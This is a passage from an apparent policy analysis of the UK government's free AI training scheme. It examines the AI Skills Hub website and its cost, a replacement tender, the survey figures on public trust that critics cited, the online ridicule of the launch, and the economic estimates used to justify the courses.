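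The most informative reply was to a peer who asked in February where the Hub held its users' data and which companies could see it. Baroness Lloyd answered that UKRI is responsible for the data and PwC processes it on UKRI's behalf, according to Parallel Parliament. The site runs on Invision Community, a commercial platform whose maker stores the data in the European Economic Area. The maker may receive the data as a service provider, and others may receive it where the law requires.

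This is a fairly ordinary arrangement, but using European servers doesn't remove the risk that the critics raised. Invision Community is made by an American firm, Invision Power Services, which could be subject to the CLOUD Act, as Microsoft is. The US authorities are unlikely to be interested in who signed up for a course on prompts. The answer also covers only the data that the Hub collects. Anyone who takes a course on Google's platform gives their details to Google, under Google's terms.

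### The skills toolkit of 2020

A previous government had already got into trouble for counting online courses badly. In 2020, during the pandemic, the Department for Education spent more than £1 million on a "skills toolkit", a website that linked to free courses in digital skills and numeracy. The department published registration and completion figures, which ministers cited in Parliament as evidence of success.

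FE Week then found that some "registrations" were only visits to a web page, and some "completions" were people who had looked at a resource for three minutes. The Office for Statistics Regulation raised concerns, and the department paused publication of the data. The toolkit closed after two years. Patel recalled the episode in the week AI Skills Boost expanded, when Sue Pember of HOLEX told her that take-up and outcomes should matter more than headline registrations.

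Both schemes send people to courses that others run, so the government relies on the providers' counts. There is no evidence that the AI Skills Boost partners count web visits as completions, and companies with proper learning platforms can record completions much more accurately than that. But the government describes their figures as "self-reported calculations" and has not published a common definition of a finished course. A short video and a nine-hour course with a final test can each add one to the total.

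Errors like those of 2020 could therefore go unnoticed for some time. The government could reduce the risk by publishing a definition and having an outside statistician check a sample of each partner's records. It also needs to count people, because its target is 10 million workers.

### The tender for a replacement website

On 5 June 2026, the day of Narayan's last answer, DSIT published a notice to sound out possible suppliers for a new website. The full tender followed in August. DSIT wants one lead supplier to merge the AI Skills Boost and AI Skills Hub services into a single site, with a budget of up to £1.5 million before VAT. The contract was due to run from October 2026 to 31 March 2029, with options to end it every 12 months and to extend it for up to a year.

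The new supplier's £1.5 million budget is the best evidence so far that the government paid too much for the first site. It works out at £50,000 a month, compared with about £268,000 a month for PwC's original term. The comparison is partly unfair to PwC, whose contract also covered events, research and support for businesses. But the new supplier has to check the courses as well as design, build and host a site with user accounts, self-assessment tools, personalised learning and digital badges. If £1.5 million is enough for all that, the first contract's much higher cost is hard to explain unless most of the money went on things other than the website.

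The new supplier will have about £600,000 a year, which may not be enough. If a reviewer spent half a day on each of 600 courses, at £500 a day, checking the catalogue once a year would cost a quarter of the annual budget. This seems affordable, but a supplier under pressure could easily save money by checking less often.

The tender addresses several practical criticisms. It makes one company responsible for course checks and accessibility, and a single site should reduce the confusion over names. The required user accounts and analytics could also produce the number MPs asked for, if the government makes providers report who finishes. The government can end the contract at yearly break points if the site is poor, which is a useful protection against lock-in.

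DSIT had listed no award by early September, and the government does not appear to have named a company to build the site since then, although the start date has passed. The break-up of DSIT may have caused a delay. Nothing in the tender's published summary prevents PwC from bidding again.

The summary also sets no limit on reliance on US suppliers for the courses or the site. It requires security and data protection but does not specify where the data must be stored or which country's companies may hold it. A British firm could win the contract and meet every requirement in the summary while hosting the site on Amazon's servers and filling it with Microsoft's courses.

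## What surveys say about public trust in AI and technology companies

The critics also cited opinion polls to show the public shares their concerns. Their three percentages, 84%, 91% and 51%, all come from one survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank that studies the social effects of data and AI and wants the government to regulate AI more firmly. The critics reported the 51% correctly, the 91% wrongly, and the 84% correctly in one of the two places they used it. The survey was about regulation, and none of its published results concerns AI training.

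### The Ada Lovelace Institute's survey

The institute polled a nationally representative sample of 1,928 UK adults in late 2025. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) gives the sample size and some of the wording. Parker is an associate director of the institute and was arguing for stricter rules. Hersey (2025) reports in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* that the results came out in early December, a day after the technology minister had in effect ruled out a general AI bill. The respondents therefore answered before the government launched the free courses.

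| Figure | Critics' article | What the critics wrote | What the institute found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | Computer Weekly | People feel excluded from decisions about AI and mistrust key institutions | People are concerned that the government will put the technology sector first when it regulates AI |
| 84% | Carmi and colleagues | People fear that the government will put its partnerships with big technology companies first when it regulates AI | The same finding, correctly described |
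| 91% | Computer Weekly | People put safe and fair use before economic gain and speed | People think it important that AI treats everyone fairly |
| 51% | Carmi and colleagues | People do not trust big technology companies to act in the public interest | The same |

### Where the second 84% came from

The only 84% finding was about the government favouring technology companies. It appears in the institute's press release, which Digital Information World republished as *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025). Two sentences earlier, a line introducing one group of results describes the public as "disenfranchised and excluded from AI decision-making". The ten critics copied that line almost word for word and attached the 84% to it.

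The mistake was easy to make because CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* put the same two statements next to each other, and a quick reader could think the 84% applied to both. But five of the ten also signed the Tech Policy Press article, which described the figure correctly within days.

The mistake matters because feeling excluded is central to the critics' democratic argument, and the best available figure for it is much lower. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) reports that 50% of people did not feel represented in decisions about AI in an earlier survey of 3,513 UK residents, which it ran with the Alan Turing Institute. The critics could still have made their point with this figure and with Parker's finding that those who expect AI to harm them, such as older people and those without higher education, feel least able to influence how the country governs it.

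The wording probably also pushed up the 84% figure. Parker describes it as concern that ministers would put the technology sector's needs "ahead of the public" when they regulate AI. Few people would say they were unconcerned about that, whatever they thought of Google or Microsoft. The figure shows that the worry is widespread, but not how strongly people feel it or whether it affects what they do.

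Carmi and colleagues used the figure more reasonably, as a sign that the public is suspicious of the government's relationship with these companies. A government that relies on Microsoft to train millions of workers may find it harder to regulate Microsoft. The survey shows that people worry about such conflicts of interest, though it had no question about whether a training partnership creates one.

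### What the 51% and 91% leave out

The public is divided over large technology companies, with 51% distrusting them and 44% trusting them. Digital Information World used the 44% figure in its headline. The margin of error for a sample of this size is about two points either way, so the true level of distrust could be slightly under half.

Distrust was higher for social media companies (69%) and the government (59%). Carmi and colleagues mentioned this but did not say what it means for their argument. If distrust were a good reason to keep Google out of adult education, it would be a better reason to keep the government out. The critics want local and community organisations to do the teaching, but the published results include no trust figure for them.

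The 91% is simply the share who think it important that people develop and use AI in ways that treat others fairly. Hardly anyone would disagree, and the question did not ask them to give anything up for it. The institute tested trade-offs separately:

- 89% agreed that companies should prove AI products safe before releasing them, even if this slows things down.
- Almost three-quarters thought that ethical or social objections could justify restricting or banning some uses of AI that are good for the economy.
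- Only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules.

The ten were broadly right about what the public prefers but used the wrong figure for it. The first two results would have supported their case nearly as well as the 91%. Both results probably overstate support a little, because people tend to agree with the statements that surveys give them.

The critics overlooked the question closest to their argument about sovereignty. The institute asked whether the government should prioritise supporting UK AI companies, even if that meant not using more powerful products from abroad. Parker reports that less than a quarter disagreed. She does not say how many agreed, and many people may have had no view, so support could be anywhere from a modest minority to about three-quarters. Even so, the low level of opposition is better evidence for the critics than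 any figure they used.

### How confident workers are

Ministers were also careless with survey evidence. The UK government's *Free AI training for all* reported that 21% of workers felt confident using AI at work, but Ipsos had surveyed them between 29 February and 7 March 2024, almost 23 months before the launch.

People have taken up AI quickly since then. In the middle of 2025, about a quarter of UK adults used AI every week, according to a Tony Blair Institute study. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half did by October 2026. The two questions may have defined AI differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large increase entirely. Confidence at work has probably risen too, so the 21% figure is probably out of date.

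Ipsos drew its sample at random, which makes the survey more reliable than most online polls. The 21% who felt confident are a share of the 591 respondents who had jobs, so the margin of error is at least three points. The word "only" in the press release also obscures the most common answer, which was neither confident nor unconfident (49%). Many of the people who gave that answer may never have had a reason to try AI at work. Another 25% felt unconfident. Men were more likely than women to feel confident (26% compared with 16%).

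The same survey contains a better argument for the programme, which ministers left out of the press release: 84% of people in work had done no AI training in the previous year. (This 84% has nothing to do with the Ada Lovelace Institute's.)

*AI Skills for Life and Work: General Public Survey Findings* (Fenton, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) gives the critics some support. When people were asked which skills mattered most for using AI in daily life, the top answers were keeping information safe and private (62%) and understanding the risks (60%). Only 28% chose communicating with AI systems. Yet 40% felt able to communicate with AI, while just 15% felt able to keep their information safe when using it. Workers gave similar answers about their jobs, and three-quarters picked at least one of privacy, risk and judging accuracy.

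Writing clear instructions for AI tools comes first in Skills England's benchmark, but people thought they needed least help with a similar skill. Their confidence may have been misplaced, since plenty of people who feel able to talk to a chatbot do it badly. The Ipsos survey also found demand for training in both using AI and understanding it. When asked what training would interest them most, 31% chose using AI to find information, 30% using it to automate things, 30% understanding what AI is and 29% understanding its ethics. A course that covered only the first two would miss about half of that demand.

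Employers mostly trained staff to use AI and did little to teach them to judge whether its output was accurate, according to Bellamy and colleagues' summary of the whole project. About six in ten employers rated their staff as good at keeping information secure while using AI, but only two in ten employees felt confident doing this. These shortfalls are a sensible reason for the state to intervene. The official benchmark includes checking accuracy, so the foundation courses could help if they teach it properly.

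### Why people avoid AI

Carmi and colleagues wrote that the government's own research, on the AI Skills Hub, shows that people do not use AI because they mistrust AI companies. The research that DSIT published with the launch instead describes distrust of AI itself, with fear and a feeling of powerlessness underlying people's complaints about misinformation. The researchers based this partly on workshops with 45 members of the public, some of whom brought up the *Terminator* films. They presented the underlying fear as their own interpretation ("we think"), so it is a weaker finding than the survey percentages.

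Other research also suggests that the companies are not the public's main concern. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* drew on an Ipsos survey of 3,727 adults in May and June 2025. The most common barrier to using AI, which 38% mentioned, was distrust of what AI produces. The technology news site DIGIT lists the next ones as privacy and data security (32%), ethics (28%) and not knowing how to use AI (25%). The institute wants Britain to adopt AI faster, but these findings are unfavourable to the technology.

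Worry about privacy is partly worry about who holds the data, so the 32% may include some people who distrust the companies. Still, the answers suggest that more people doubt the product than object to its maker. A how-to course would directly help the quarter who don't know how to use AI. It would do less for people who think a chatbot's answers are unreliable, unless it also taught them to check the answers, and it might do nothing for people with an ethical objection.

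More recent surveys show the same worries. In DSIT's own poll, run between November 2025 and March 2026, 74% were worried about accuracy. Among 2,900 full-time workers in Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise*, the biggest concern about using AI at work was becoming too dependent on it (42%), followed by losing critical skills (35%). The concern about dependence applies to AI in general, including British software as much as American.

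Businesses give more practical reasons for not adopting AI. The most common are that they see no need for it and that they lack the skills, according to the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*. Training addresses the lack of skills. Fewer firms cite ethical concerns, but those that do rate them as the most serious barrier.

### Who people want to teach them

No UK survey from 2026 seems to have asked adults who should provide their AI training. The closest is a King's College London survey, for which the polling company Opinium questioned 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April. *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that respondents named schools (35%), the government (34%) and universities or colleges (26%) as most responsible for preparing young people for changes in work. Critics of the programme might find this encouraging because none of these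 sells AI, but people who want schools to teach children may well have no objection to an office worker taking a Microsoft course.

The same researchers found that 53% supported a tax on companies to pay for retraining, and 66% wanted close regulation of AI firms even if it slowed innovation. Someone could hold both views and still be happy for those firms to supply the courses, especially free ones.

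HRreview's *Staff demand AI training as trust in govt support fades* reports a 2025 survey in which 46% of UK adults said that business, government, academia and civil society should share responsibility for AI training. Business and government are both well represented in AI Skills Boost, but the industry partners made the foundation courses. On this evidence, the public would probably like a wider mix of providers and would not mind technology companies being among them.

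### Whether distrust keeps people away

People often use products from companies they dislike. In autumn 2026, YouGov found that three in five Britons had a negative view of AI companies (Hale, 2026, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*). Tobacco and gambling firms did far worse (YouGov, *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*). Half the population was using AI every week. If 60% dislike the companies and 50% use AI weekly, at least 10% must do both, and the real overlap is probably much larger.

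The April survey, King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), shows a similar tension. It found that 48% of respondents would rather avoid technologies based on AI, while 43% said they would use AI in future and 26% said they would not. Since only 26% said they would not use AI, many of those who would rather avoid it evidently did not rule out using it. However, those who would rather avoid AI and those who said they would use it could be mostly different people, since 48% and 43% add up to less than 100%.

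People may not be able to avoid AI at work. In Britain, 32% of workers use AI in their jobs, according to YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI*. Of those, 58% use Microsoft's Copilot and 48% use ChatGPT. Someone whose employer has bought Copilot may use it daily without trusting Microsoft, so use is poor evidence of trust. Distrust is also poor evidence that people will refuse a course.

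Trust in an organisation also depends on what it is doing. In DSIT's poll, 72% were comfortable with the government using data to find patterns and trends, compared with 54% for businesses. When the purpose was making better decisions and delivering services, the figure was 77% for both. Similarly, people may distrust a company's lobbying and still rely on its instructions for using its products. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked about companies acting in the public interest, which is closer to trusting their lobbying than trusting their instructions.

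A polling company could settle much of this fairly cheaply. It could describe the same free 20-minute course to several thousand adults, randomly telling some that Google made it and others that a university, a local library or Sage did, and ask whether they would take it. If the Google version did about as well as the rest, distrust would be a weak argument for changing the supplier. If far fewer people wanted it, ministers would have a practical reason to bring in other providers, even if they rejected the critics' other arguments.

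## How the launch was ridiculed online

No pollster seems to have asked the public about the free courses when they launched, but many people commented online. The jokes started on the evening of 27 January 2026, before Kendall had given her speech. Most were about the companies that sell AI, the website, or AI itself. Few mentioned Britain's dependence on the United States, which the longer critiques emphasised in February.

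### The posts on Bluesky

On 29 January 2026, the British humour site The Poke published *The UK Government’s enthusiastic launch of free AI training for all*, a collection of 17 hostile posts, most of them from the social network Bluesky.

The historian Greg Jenner objected to the suppliers: "We don't need AI training sponsored by the tech firms selling it." He wanted people to learn what AI can't do, and what might happen if they trusted their lives to it. Another user, Aviv Or, wanted the government to pay for courses in critical thinking and digital literacy. Or thought the courses on offer would teach people to surrender their abilities to an algorithm.

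Theo Priestley suspected that the state was finding users for unprofitable AI companies to make them look better to investors. Carmi and colleagues made a more careful version of this argument 13 days later. The argument fits a company like OpenAI much better than the programme's partners, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among the most profitable companies in the world. Priestley also described a massive deal at the taxpayer's expense, but the government pays nothing for the partners' courses. The Poke imagined Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman diving into gold coins, but of their companies only Amazon, which Bezos founded, was a partner.

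Other people wanted no training at all. A user called Roy wrote, "Just show me how to turn it off and uninstall it," at 10.42 pm on 27 January, presumably after seeing an early news report. Pete Olusoga offered his own free AI training, telling people that AI was useless and was killing the planet, and that they should stop using it. Nick Stone, complaining about the use of AI to teach children, called it "a pocket calculator with a personality disorder that boils the sea". He may have had another policy in mind, because the free courses are for adults.

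No course could please all these people. Jenner might welcome a university or library course that focused on AI's limits, but Olusoga and Roy presumably wouldn't, whoever made it. A course could at least cover AI's effect on the environment, which the official benchmark does not explicitly mention.

An editor picked these 17 posts for being funny and hostile, and Bluesky's users are not a cross-section of the public, so the posts can't show how common these views were. They do show how quickly people with no obvious connection to the critics reached similar complaints. By midday on 28 January, they had objected to the sellers' role, asked for critical thinking instead and guessed at a commercial motive. The critics had been asking for independent teaching since July 2025, so they didn't get the idea from Bluesky.

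Jenner, Or and Priestley objected to sellers teaching people about their own products. They did not mention that the companies were American, and their objection would apply equally to Sage, which is British.

### Kalam and the bookmarks site

The mockery of the website came mostly from web developers. Kalam, who called the AI Skills Hub a £4.1 million "bookmarks site" in a blog post on 28 January, complained that the button for enrolling on a course was tiny. Anyone who missed it and scrolled down found only a comment section. A link at the top of the site led to a "Skills & Training Gap Analysis" that was closed to the public. He was sure that PwC had "vibecoded" the site, meaning that somebody had let an AI write the code without much care.

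Commenters on other sites offered the more ordinary explanation that the Hub ran on Invision Community, off-the-shelf software for online forums. A minister confirmed this a month later, in the answer that Parallel Parliament republished. Forum software would also explain the comment section.

"Bookmarks site" was a fair description, since the Hub mostly linked to other sites. But UK Research and Innovation had asked for a catalogue of other organisations' training, so Kalam's complaint that PwC had written none of the courses was a criticism of what the government had ordered.

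Kalam also predicted that almost nobody would use the site. This seemed reasonable on launch day, but tens of thousands of people registered in the following weeks. Some may have signed up to ridicule the site, since viewing the catalogue required an account.

He was angriest about the money, which he contrasted with NHS waiting lists and crumbling schools. He wanted the work to go to small British web firms. His complaint slightly resembles the critics' argument about sovereignty, but his target was PwC, a multinational network headquartered in London.

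### Hacker News and the price of a website

A user called JustSkyfall soon submitted the post to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, under the title *The UK paid £4.1M for a bookmarks site*. JustSkyfall is probably Kalam, who uses similar names elsewhere. Four hours later the submission had 65 comments and 241 points, which come from readers' votes. After about a week it had 402 points, according to frontpage, a site that mirrors Hacker News. By then someone, presumably a moderator, had replaced the joke in the title with a plain statement that PwC had delivered the Hub for £4.1 million.

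Most of the commenters attacked PwC or how governments buy things. One argued that civil servants choose big consultancies because nobody will blame them for the choice, and that the consultancies charge accordingly. Another pointed out that Labour had avoided a mayoral election by preventing Andy Burnham from standing for Parliament that month, and that the election would have cost about £4 million, roughly the price of the website.

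Several people alleged bribes or kickbacks without offering evidence. The most specific quoted an openDemocracy report that Labour had accepted more than £230,000 worth of free staff from PwC and another accounting firm, EY, since 2020, but then attributed the whole sum to PwC. Even the correct version would not show that the free staff had influenced a contract that 11 bidders competed for.

One commenter who had read the tender pointed out that it described the work as suitable for small and medium-sized companies, which weakens Kalam's complaint that the government had left them out. Others said such companies might still not bid, because a contract this size could equal a small firm's annual turnover and the firm might not survive losing it. One gave the example of a cloud company competing with Amazon that he said had failed after HMRC, the tax authority, replaced it.

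Plenty of people also guessed what the site should have cost. DSIT's later budget for a replacement gives something to compare the guesses with:

| Who named the price | Amount |
|---|---|
| Kalam, for a small web firm | Under £207,000 (5% of PwC's contract) |
| A former consultant on Slashdot | About £410,000 |
| A Hacker News commenter, for a team of civil servants | About £500,000 |
| DSIT, for the replacement site | Up to £1.5 million |
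| PwC's contract | £4.15 million |

All three guesses were much too low if DSIT's budget is realistic, but they covered only the visible pages, while the budget also pays for checking courses and running the site until 2029. A commenter who had looked at the tender worked out that £4 million would pay for about 15 consultants for 18 months, and thought this was roughly right for a job that included finding courses and dealing with the organisations involved.

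Another defender argued that £4.1 million would be incredibly cheap if the site improved the skills of 10 million people even slightly. That would be 41p per person. But almost all the training that counts towards the target happens outside the Hub, so the site can't be credited with training 10 million people.

Very few of the commenters discussed the courses. One said that some were really good. Another was surprised that they left out basics like how developers train a model and how much text it can handle at once, and compared them to a White House summit on AI education that had also disappointed him. His complaint is similar to the criticism that the official benchmark omits how AI works, although he wanted more technical detail than most office workers would need.

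American suppliers bothered the commenters even less. One said the government should simply have linked to DeepLearning.AI, an American company, and another suggested prizes on Kaggle, a data science competition site owned by Google. Hacker News users did have some interest in digital sovereignty, as a link to France's open-source office software had 682 points in the same week that Kalam's post had 402. One commenter regretted that Britain had no leading AI model of its own, but most objected mainly to a consultancy charging millions for a list of links.

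Hacker News is international and its readers know a lot about software, so the thread is useful for technical points, such as the identification of Invision Community, but is poor evidence of what British workers thought of the offer. Some people may also have voted for the item only because they found it interesting.

### How the story changed as it spread

On 30 January a second technology site, Slashdot, covered the story in *The UK Paid $5.65 Million For a Bookmarks Site* (2026). Kalam had written that he was "fairly certain" one Salesforce course was older than PwC's contract. Slashdot's summary stated as fact that the programme's site sent people to courses that existed before the contract was awarded. This was probably true of many of the courses, but Kalam hadn't checked, and Slashdot cited nobody else.

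One Slashdot reader attributed the price to the government's fear of fraud, arguing that it writes rules only the largest companies can follow and would rather overpay a hundredfold than risk losing a small sum to a crook. On this view, the government also loses the in-house skill to judge whether a bid is any good. The theory is plausible for government technology in general, but this contract drew 11 bids, so the rules apparently did not deter everyone.

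In early February the ten critics called the Hub "simply a bookmark or affiliate list" in Computer Weekly. They may have taken "bookmark" from Kalam. "Affiliate" was a new and stronger criticism, because affiliate sites earn commission on the sales they generate, and there is no sign that the Hub did. In April, Grace (2026) was still repeating Kalam's claims in *UK Procurement Approach Pays Heavy Poundage for a Bookmark Site*, and added that she had seen better-looking sites on the dark web.

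### Newton-Rex's post and the AI Shills Hub

Ed Newton-Rex posted on X about the site's course that taught US copyright law, and the course came down the same day. His post did more to change the site than the jokes about its price. Kalam credited Newton-Rex for the picture of the course in Kalam's own post, and the error reached Slashdot through Kalam.

Newton-Rex told Lovelace he was also shocked that only one course on the site mentioned concerns about intellectual property. He then made a parody site, the AI Shills Hub, according to Glide Publishing Platform's *Skills, shills and poison pills*. Glide sells software to publishers, who have a strong interest in copyright, and its article was among the angriest. It reported a colleague's joke that the official site was like the tobacco company Philip Morris running a course on the dangers of smoking.

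The tobacco joke works well against a Google course on AI, but Glide aimed it at a course on copyright from a London e-learning firm that doesn't sell AI models. Glide also mocked an exercise that showed a famous face from a Vermeer painting in an AI-generated scene, with a question about why the original artist should get the credit. Glide took this as contempt for artists, but a teacher might ask the same question to start a discussion, and the question alone doesn't show which answer was expected.

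### What the politicians and PwC said

The Conservatives called the website "embarrassing" and accused the government of wasting taxpayers' money, according to EVinfo's summary of The Telegraph's report. Like Kalam, they criticised the site and its cost, not the American companies. The criticism was slightly awkward for them because the site was probably planned while they were in office, though Labour ministers offered it to every adult.

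DSIT answered only the complaint about copyright. Its spokesperson said the department took the accuracy and relevance of everything on the Hub seriously, but that same day it removed a course for teaching the wrong country's law. PwC does not appear to have replied to the mockery. Its only known statement from that week is the launch release, in which PwC UK called the programme one of the most ambitious of its kind in the world.

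Web designers also made fun of the site. One remarked in Content Design London's review that 2011 wanted its navigation back. The site's name confused the reviewers too, and when DSIT advertised for a replacement site in August, it called the new site the "AI Skills Boost Hub".

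## Whether short AI courses help workers and the economy

Few of the people who mocked the launch asked whether short AI courses help those who take them. Officials justified the programme with figures of £400 billion and £140 billion, but both are estimates of what AI might add to the whole economy by 2030, with or without these courses. DSIT's estimate for the programme itself was about £7.7 billion a year, and the most important number in that calculation is an assumption. Some evidence from Google indicates that a few hours of live training gets people to use AI more, but that training was longer and better supported than a 20-minute online course.

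### Google's £400 billion

On launch day Smith wrote that AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030, but that a lack of skills was holding Britain back. The figure comes from *Google's Impact in the UK 2023* (2023), a report Google commissioned from the consultancy Public First. Officials knew this, because Skills England's *Executive summary with introduction and next steps* (2025) traces the figure through the AI Opportunities Action Plan to the Google report.

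Kendall's £400 billion figure comes from a report by the consultancy Public First, which estimated it for AI from any supplier. Public First valued Google's own products separately, at £118 billion in 2023. The ten critics were therefore wrong to suggest in Computer Weekly that the figure covers only Google when they complained that the report "only focuses on the positive impact of Google technologies in the UK". They had a point about "positive", because the estimate leaves out the effect on some jobs and businesses, according to HRreview's *AI to boost UK economy by £400bn says Google report*.

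The method is a better reason to doubt the estimate. Public First took a US database of 17,000 work tasks in about 800 occupations and used a language model to estimate how likely AI was to at least halve the time each task took. It weighted the tasks by their importance to each job, combined the results using US employment and wages, and matched the American occupations to British ones. The result is a rough estimate of the time AI could save if people used it wherever it helped. Public First also assumed that the full effect would take 10 to 20 years. A figure for 2030 therefore depends heavily on how fast people take up AI, but the published steps include no adoption rate for that year.

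Google said in *Unlocking the AI-powered opportunity in the UK* (2023) that AI could create this value "under the right conditions". Debbie Weinstein, who wrote the report's foreword as head of Google UK, was less careful when the training partnership began in June 2025. She said in the UK government press release that she looked forward to helping "unlock a £400 billion economic boost", but did not mention that Google had commissioned the estimate.

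Critics who worry about Google's influence could have made a stronger case by citing its policy recommendations. The 2023 report proposed a national system to accredit short courses, including "micro-credits" that build up into larger qualifications. Google and Public First's *AI Works* (2025) recommended that Skills England support something similar for short AI modules. In January 2026 Skills England began awarding badges for short AI courses made by Google and other companies. The government's scheme resembles part of what Google had requested, but many others also favour short, stackable courses, so the resemblance doesn't show that the scheme resulted from Google's lobbying.

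### DSIT's £140 billion

The launch publicity used a different number, saying AI adoption could unlock "up to £140 billion in annual economic output", according to the version in Creative Lancashire's *Government & Industry Programme Offers Free AI Training for All* (2026). DSIT derived this figure from OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over a decade.

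The UK government's explainer gives the calculation for a medium case. Output here means gross value added, which is the value of what the economy produces minus the cost of the inputs it uses up.

1. Adoption of AI starts at 5% in 2024 and grows by the same proportion each year until it reaches 47% in 2034. In 2030, six years in, it is 5% × (47 ÷ 5)^(6/10) = 19.2%.
2. That is 19.2 ÷ 47 = 40.8% of the level in 2034.
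3. Productivity growth of 0.97% a year, compounded over ten years, comes to 10.1%.
4. DSIT assumes that the gains arrive in step with adoption, so the gain by 2030 is 10.1% × 40.8% = 4.1%.
5. DSIT expects output of £2,840 billion in 2030 without this gain, and 4.1% of that is £117 billion.

The same steps roughly reproduce the ends of DSIT's range:

| Case | Adoption in 2034 | Adoption in 2030 | Productivity gain by 2030 | Extra output in 2030 |
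|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 14.7% | 2.0% | £55 billion |
| Medium | 47% | 19.2% | 4.1% | £117 billion |
| Rapid | 60% | 22.2% | 5.0% | £140 billion |

The publicity quoted the top of a range that starts at £55 billion, and DSIT called the whole estimate highly uncertain. Even the top is far below Google's £400 billion, which is about 14% of DSIT's baseline for 2030. In the rapid case, the productivity gain is still only 13.5% in 2034. Smith, the chair of Skills England, used the £400 billion figure on the day DSIT published its estimate. If the figure meant extra output per year, as Public First later described it, it was nearly three times DSIT's highest estimate.

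DSIT's range could turn out too low. It assumes no significant improvement in what AI can do, and AI has already improved a great deal. The adoption curve also looks slow. It implies that about 6% of the economy had adopted AI in 2025, when ministers were saying that one in six firms already used it. The medium curve doesn't reach one in six until 2030. The two measures probably differ, but if they are roughly comparable, adoption is years ahead of the model. That would be good for the economy, but it would slightly weaken the case for the programme, because businesses would have been taking up AI quickly before the free courses existed.

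The *AI Skills Report* from the CBI, one of the programme's partners, gives another estimate of £47 billion a year from full adoption, which it attributes to government analysis. These estimates vary too widely to be much use for deciding whether to fund a particular course.

### What the courses themselves might add

DSIT's estimate for AI Skills Boost is much simpler:

10,000,000 workers × £77,000 × 1% = £7.7 billion a year

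DSIT multiplied 10 million by 1% of £77,000, the average output of a British worker in 2024, and rounded the answer down to "over £7.5 billion". The 10 million is a target, and the 1% is an assumption that DSIT described as cautious. DSIT called this result highly uncertain too.

In a 37-hour week, 1% is about 22 minutes. Someone who took one of the shortest courses would therefore have to save slightly more time than the course took, every week, for as long as the estimate is meant to apply. Someone who starts drafting routine emails with AI could easily save that much, but learners who don't change how they work, or who already used AI well, would gain nothing. The average gain would be 1% if, for example, one learner in ten became 10% more productive and the rest didn't change.

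DSIT supported its assumption with International Monetary Fund research that found AI skills in the UK are associated with wages 7.5% to 8% higher within the same occupation. This is weak support for a beginners' course. People with AI skills may earn more because they are more capable generally or work for better firms, and employers who pay extra for AI skills probably want more skill than a beginners' badge shows.

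The gains may also wear off. In his review for DSIT, Procter put the average lifespan of a skill at under three years, so some of what people learned in 2026 will be out of date by 2030. DSIT's calculation also depends on 10 million different people taking courses, but the government has so far counted completed courses rather than people.

Even so, the programme could be worthwhile with a gain far below 1%. If ten million people each spent 20 minutes of working time on a course, the lost output would be roughly £160 million, assuming a working year of 1,600 hours. A gain of about 0.02% for one year would cover that. The public cost of the website is tiny by comparison. This is the best economic argument for the free courses, and it applies equally to a course from a university or from Sage.

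It remains unclear who benefits. Carmi and colleagues expected "limited economic gains that are not equitably shared with the wider public". DSIT's £7.7 billion figure measures output, not pay, so it doesn't contradict them. A worker who finishes reports sooner might get a raise, a lighter workload or more reports to write.

### Google's training pilots

*AI Works* is the most detailed British evidence on whether brief training changes what people do. Google and Public First worked with two academy trusts, which run groups of schools, the trade union Community, and the small-business network Enterprise Nation. The training varied:

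- School staff had a workshop of two and a half hours, then optional online sessions and individual support over two months.
- Union members had three one-hour sessions, with individual help for those who wanted it.
- Small-business workers had nine short online sessions or a single full day in person.

Google and Public First surveyed the participants before the training, straight afterwards and three months later. About 100 people in each group answered the last survey. By then, the share using AI at least a few times a week had risen from 37% to 71%. Daily use rose from 19% to 47% among school staff and from 29% to 60% in small businesses. Among women over 55 it rose from 9% to 29%, though that sample was small. Participants thought they were saving the equivalent of 122 hours a year.

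Public First wrote that this was not a formal academic study. It followed the same groups over time but did not compare them with similar workers who had no training. In Public First's polls of the wider workforce, the share of workers using generative AI rose only from 28% to 34% over roughly the same period, so the general spread of AI probably explains little of the increase among trainees. Selection is a bigger problem, because people who agree to AI training may be about to start using AI anyway, and those who stopped using it after the training may be less likely to answer a survey three months later.

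The estimate of 122 hours saved is more doubtful than the increase in use. It amounts to nearly 8% of a working year, about eight times the gain DSIT assumed. People can easily misjudge how long a task would have taken without AI, and may forget the time they spent correcting its mistakes. Public First also modelled a return of £10 for every £1 spent on training, but that figure is only as reliable as its assumptions about the benefits.

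The outcome Google measured most thoroughly was use of AI, and Google benefits commercially from more use whether or not anyone's work improves. The training also made people more optimistic about technology's effect on society, by 22 percentage points among school staff, which the programme's critics could fairly call successful advertising. However, many participants reported that they had started checking answers across several tools and thinking about confidential data. Although self-reported, these habits count against the idea that training from a supplier must produce uncritical users.

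The pilots also suggest that a general online course may miss the main obstacle. In Public First's national polls, more than 80% of workers were confident about AI, compared with the 21% that ministers quoted, but most thought it was irrelevant to their jobs. Workers also wanted their employers' explicit permission to use it. A trainer who knows that a teacher spends her evenings planning lessons can show her something useful, and her school can tell her that using AI is allowed, but a course for every adult in the country can't do either. Public First found no significant difference between online and in-person training, which is encouraging for large-scale training, but its online sessions were still designed for particular groups of workers.

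### What Skills England's study found

*What Works for AI Upskilling in the UK* (Ameen, 2026), published in June, is the government's main research on good AI training. Nisreen Ameen of Royal Holloway, University of London, carried it out in partnership with Skills England. She held 23 workshops with about 150 organisations, prepared ten case studies and surveyed 536 organisations.

Her evidence shows what employers and trainers dislike better than it shows what works. She ran the survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people complete small tasks for a fee. The sample had too many London firms to be representative, and 97% of the organisations already used AI. She found nine of the ten case studies through the workshops, where participants had pointed out promising examples. Skills England's *Supporting case studies* (2026) warns that the organisations reported their own results,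 which nobody audited. Airbus, for instance, reported that in a trial with about 2,000 staff, the average user of an AI assistant saved up to four hours a week. That figure doesn't separate the benefit of the training from that of having the assistant.

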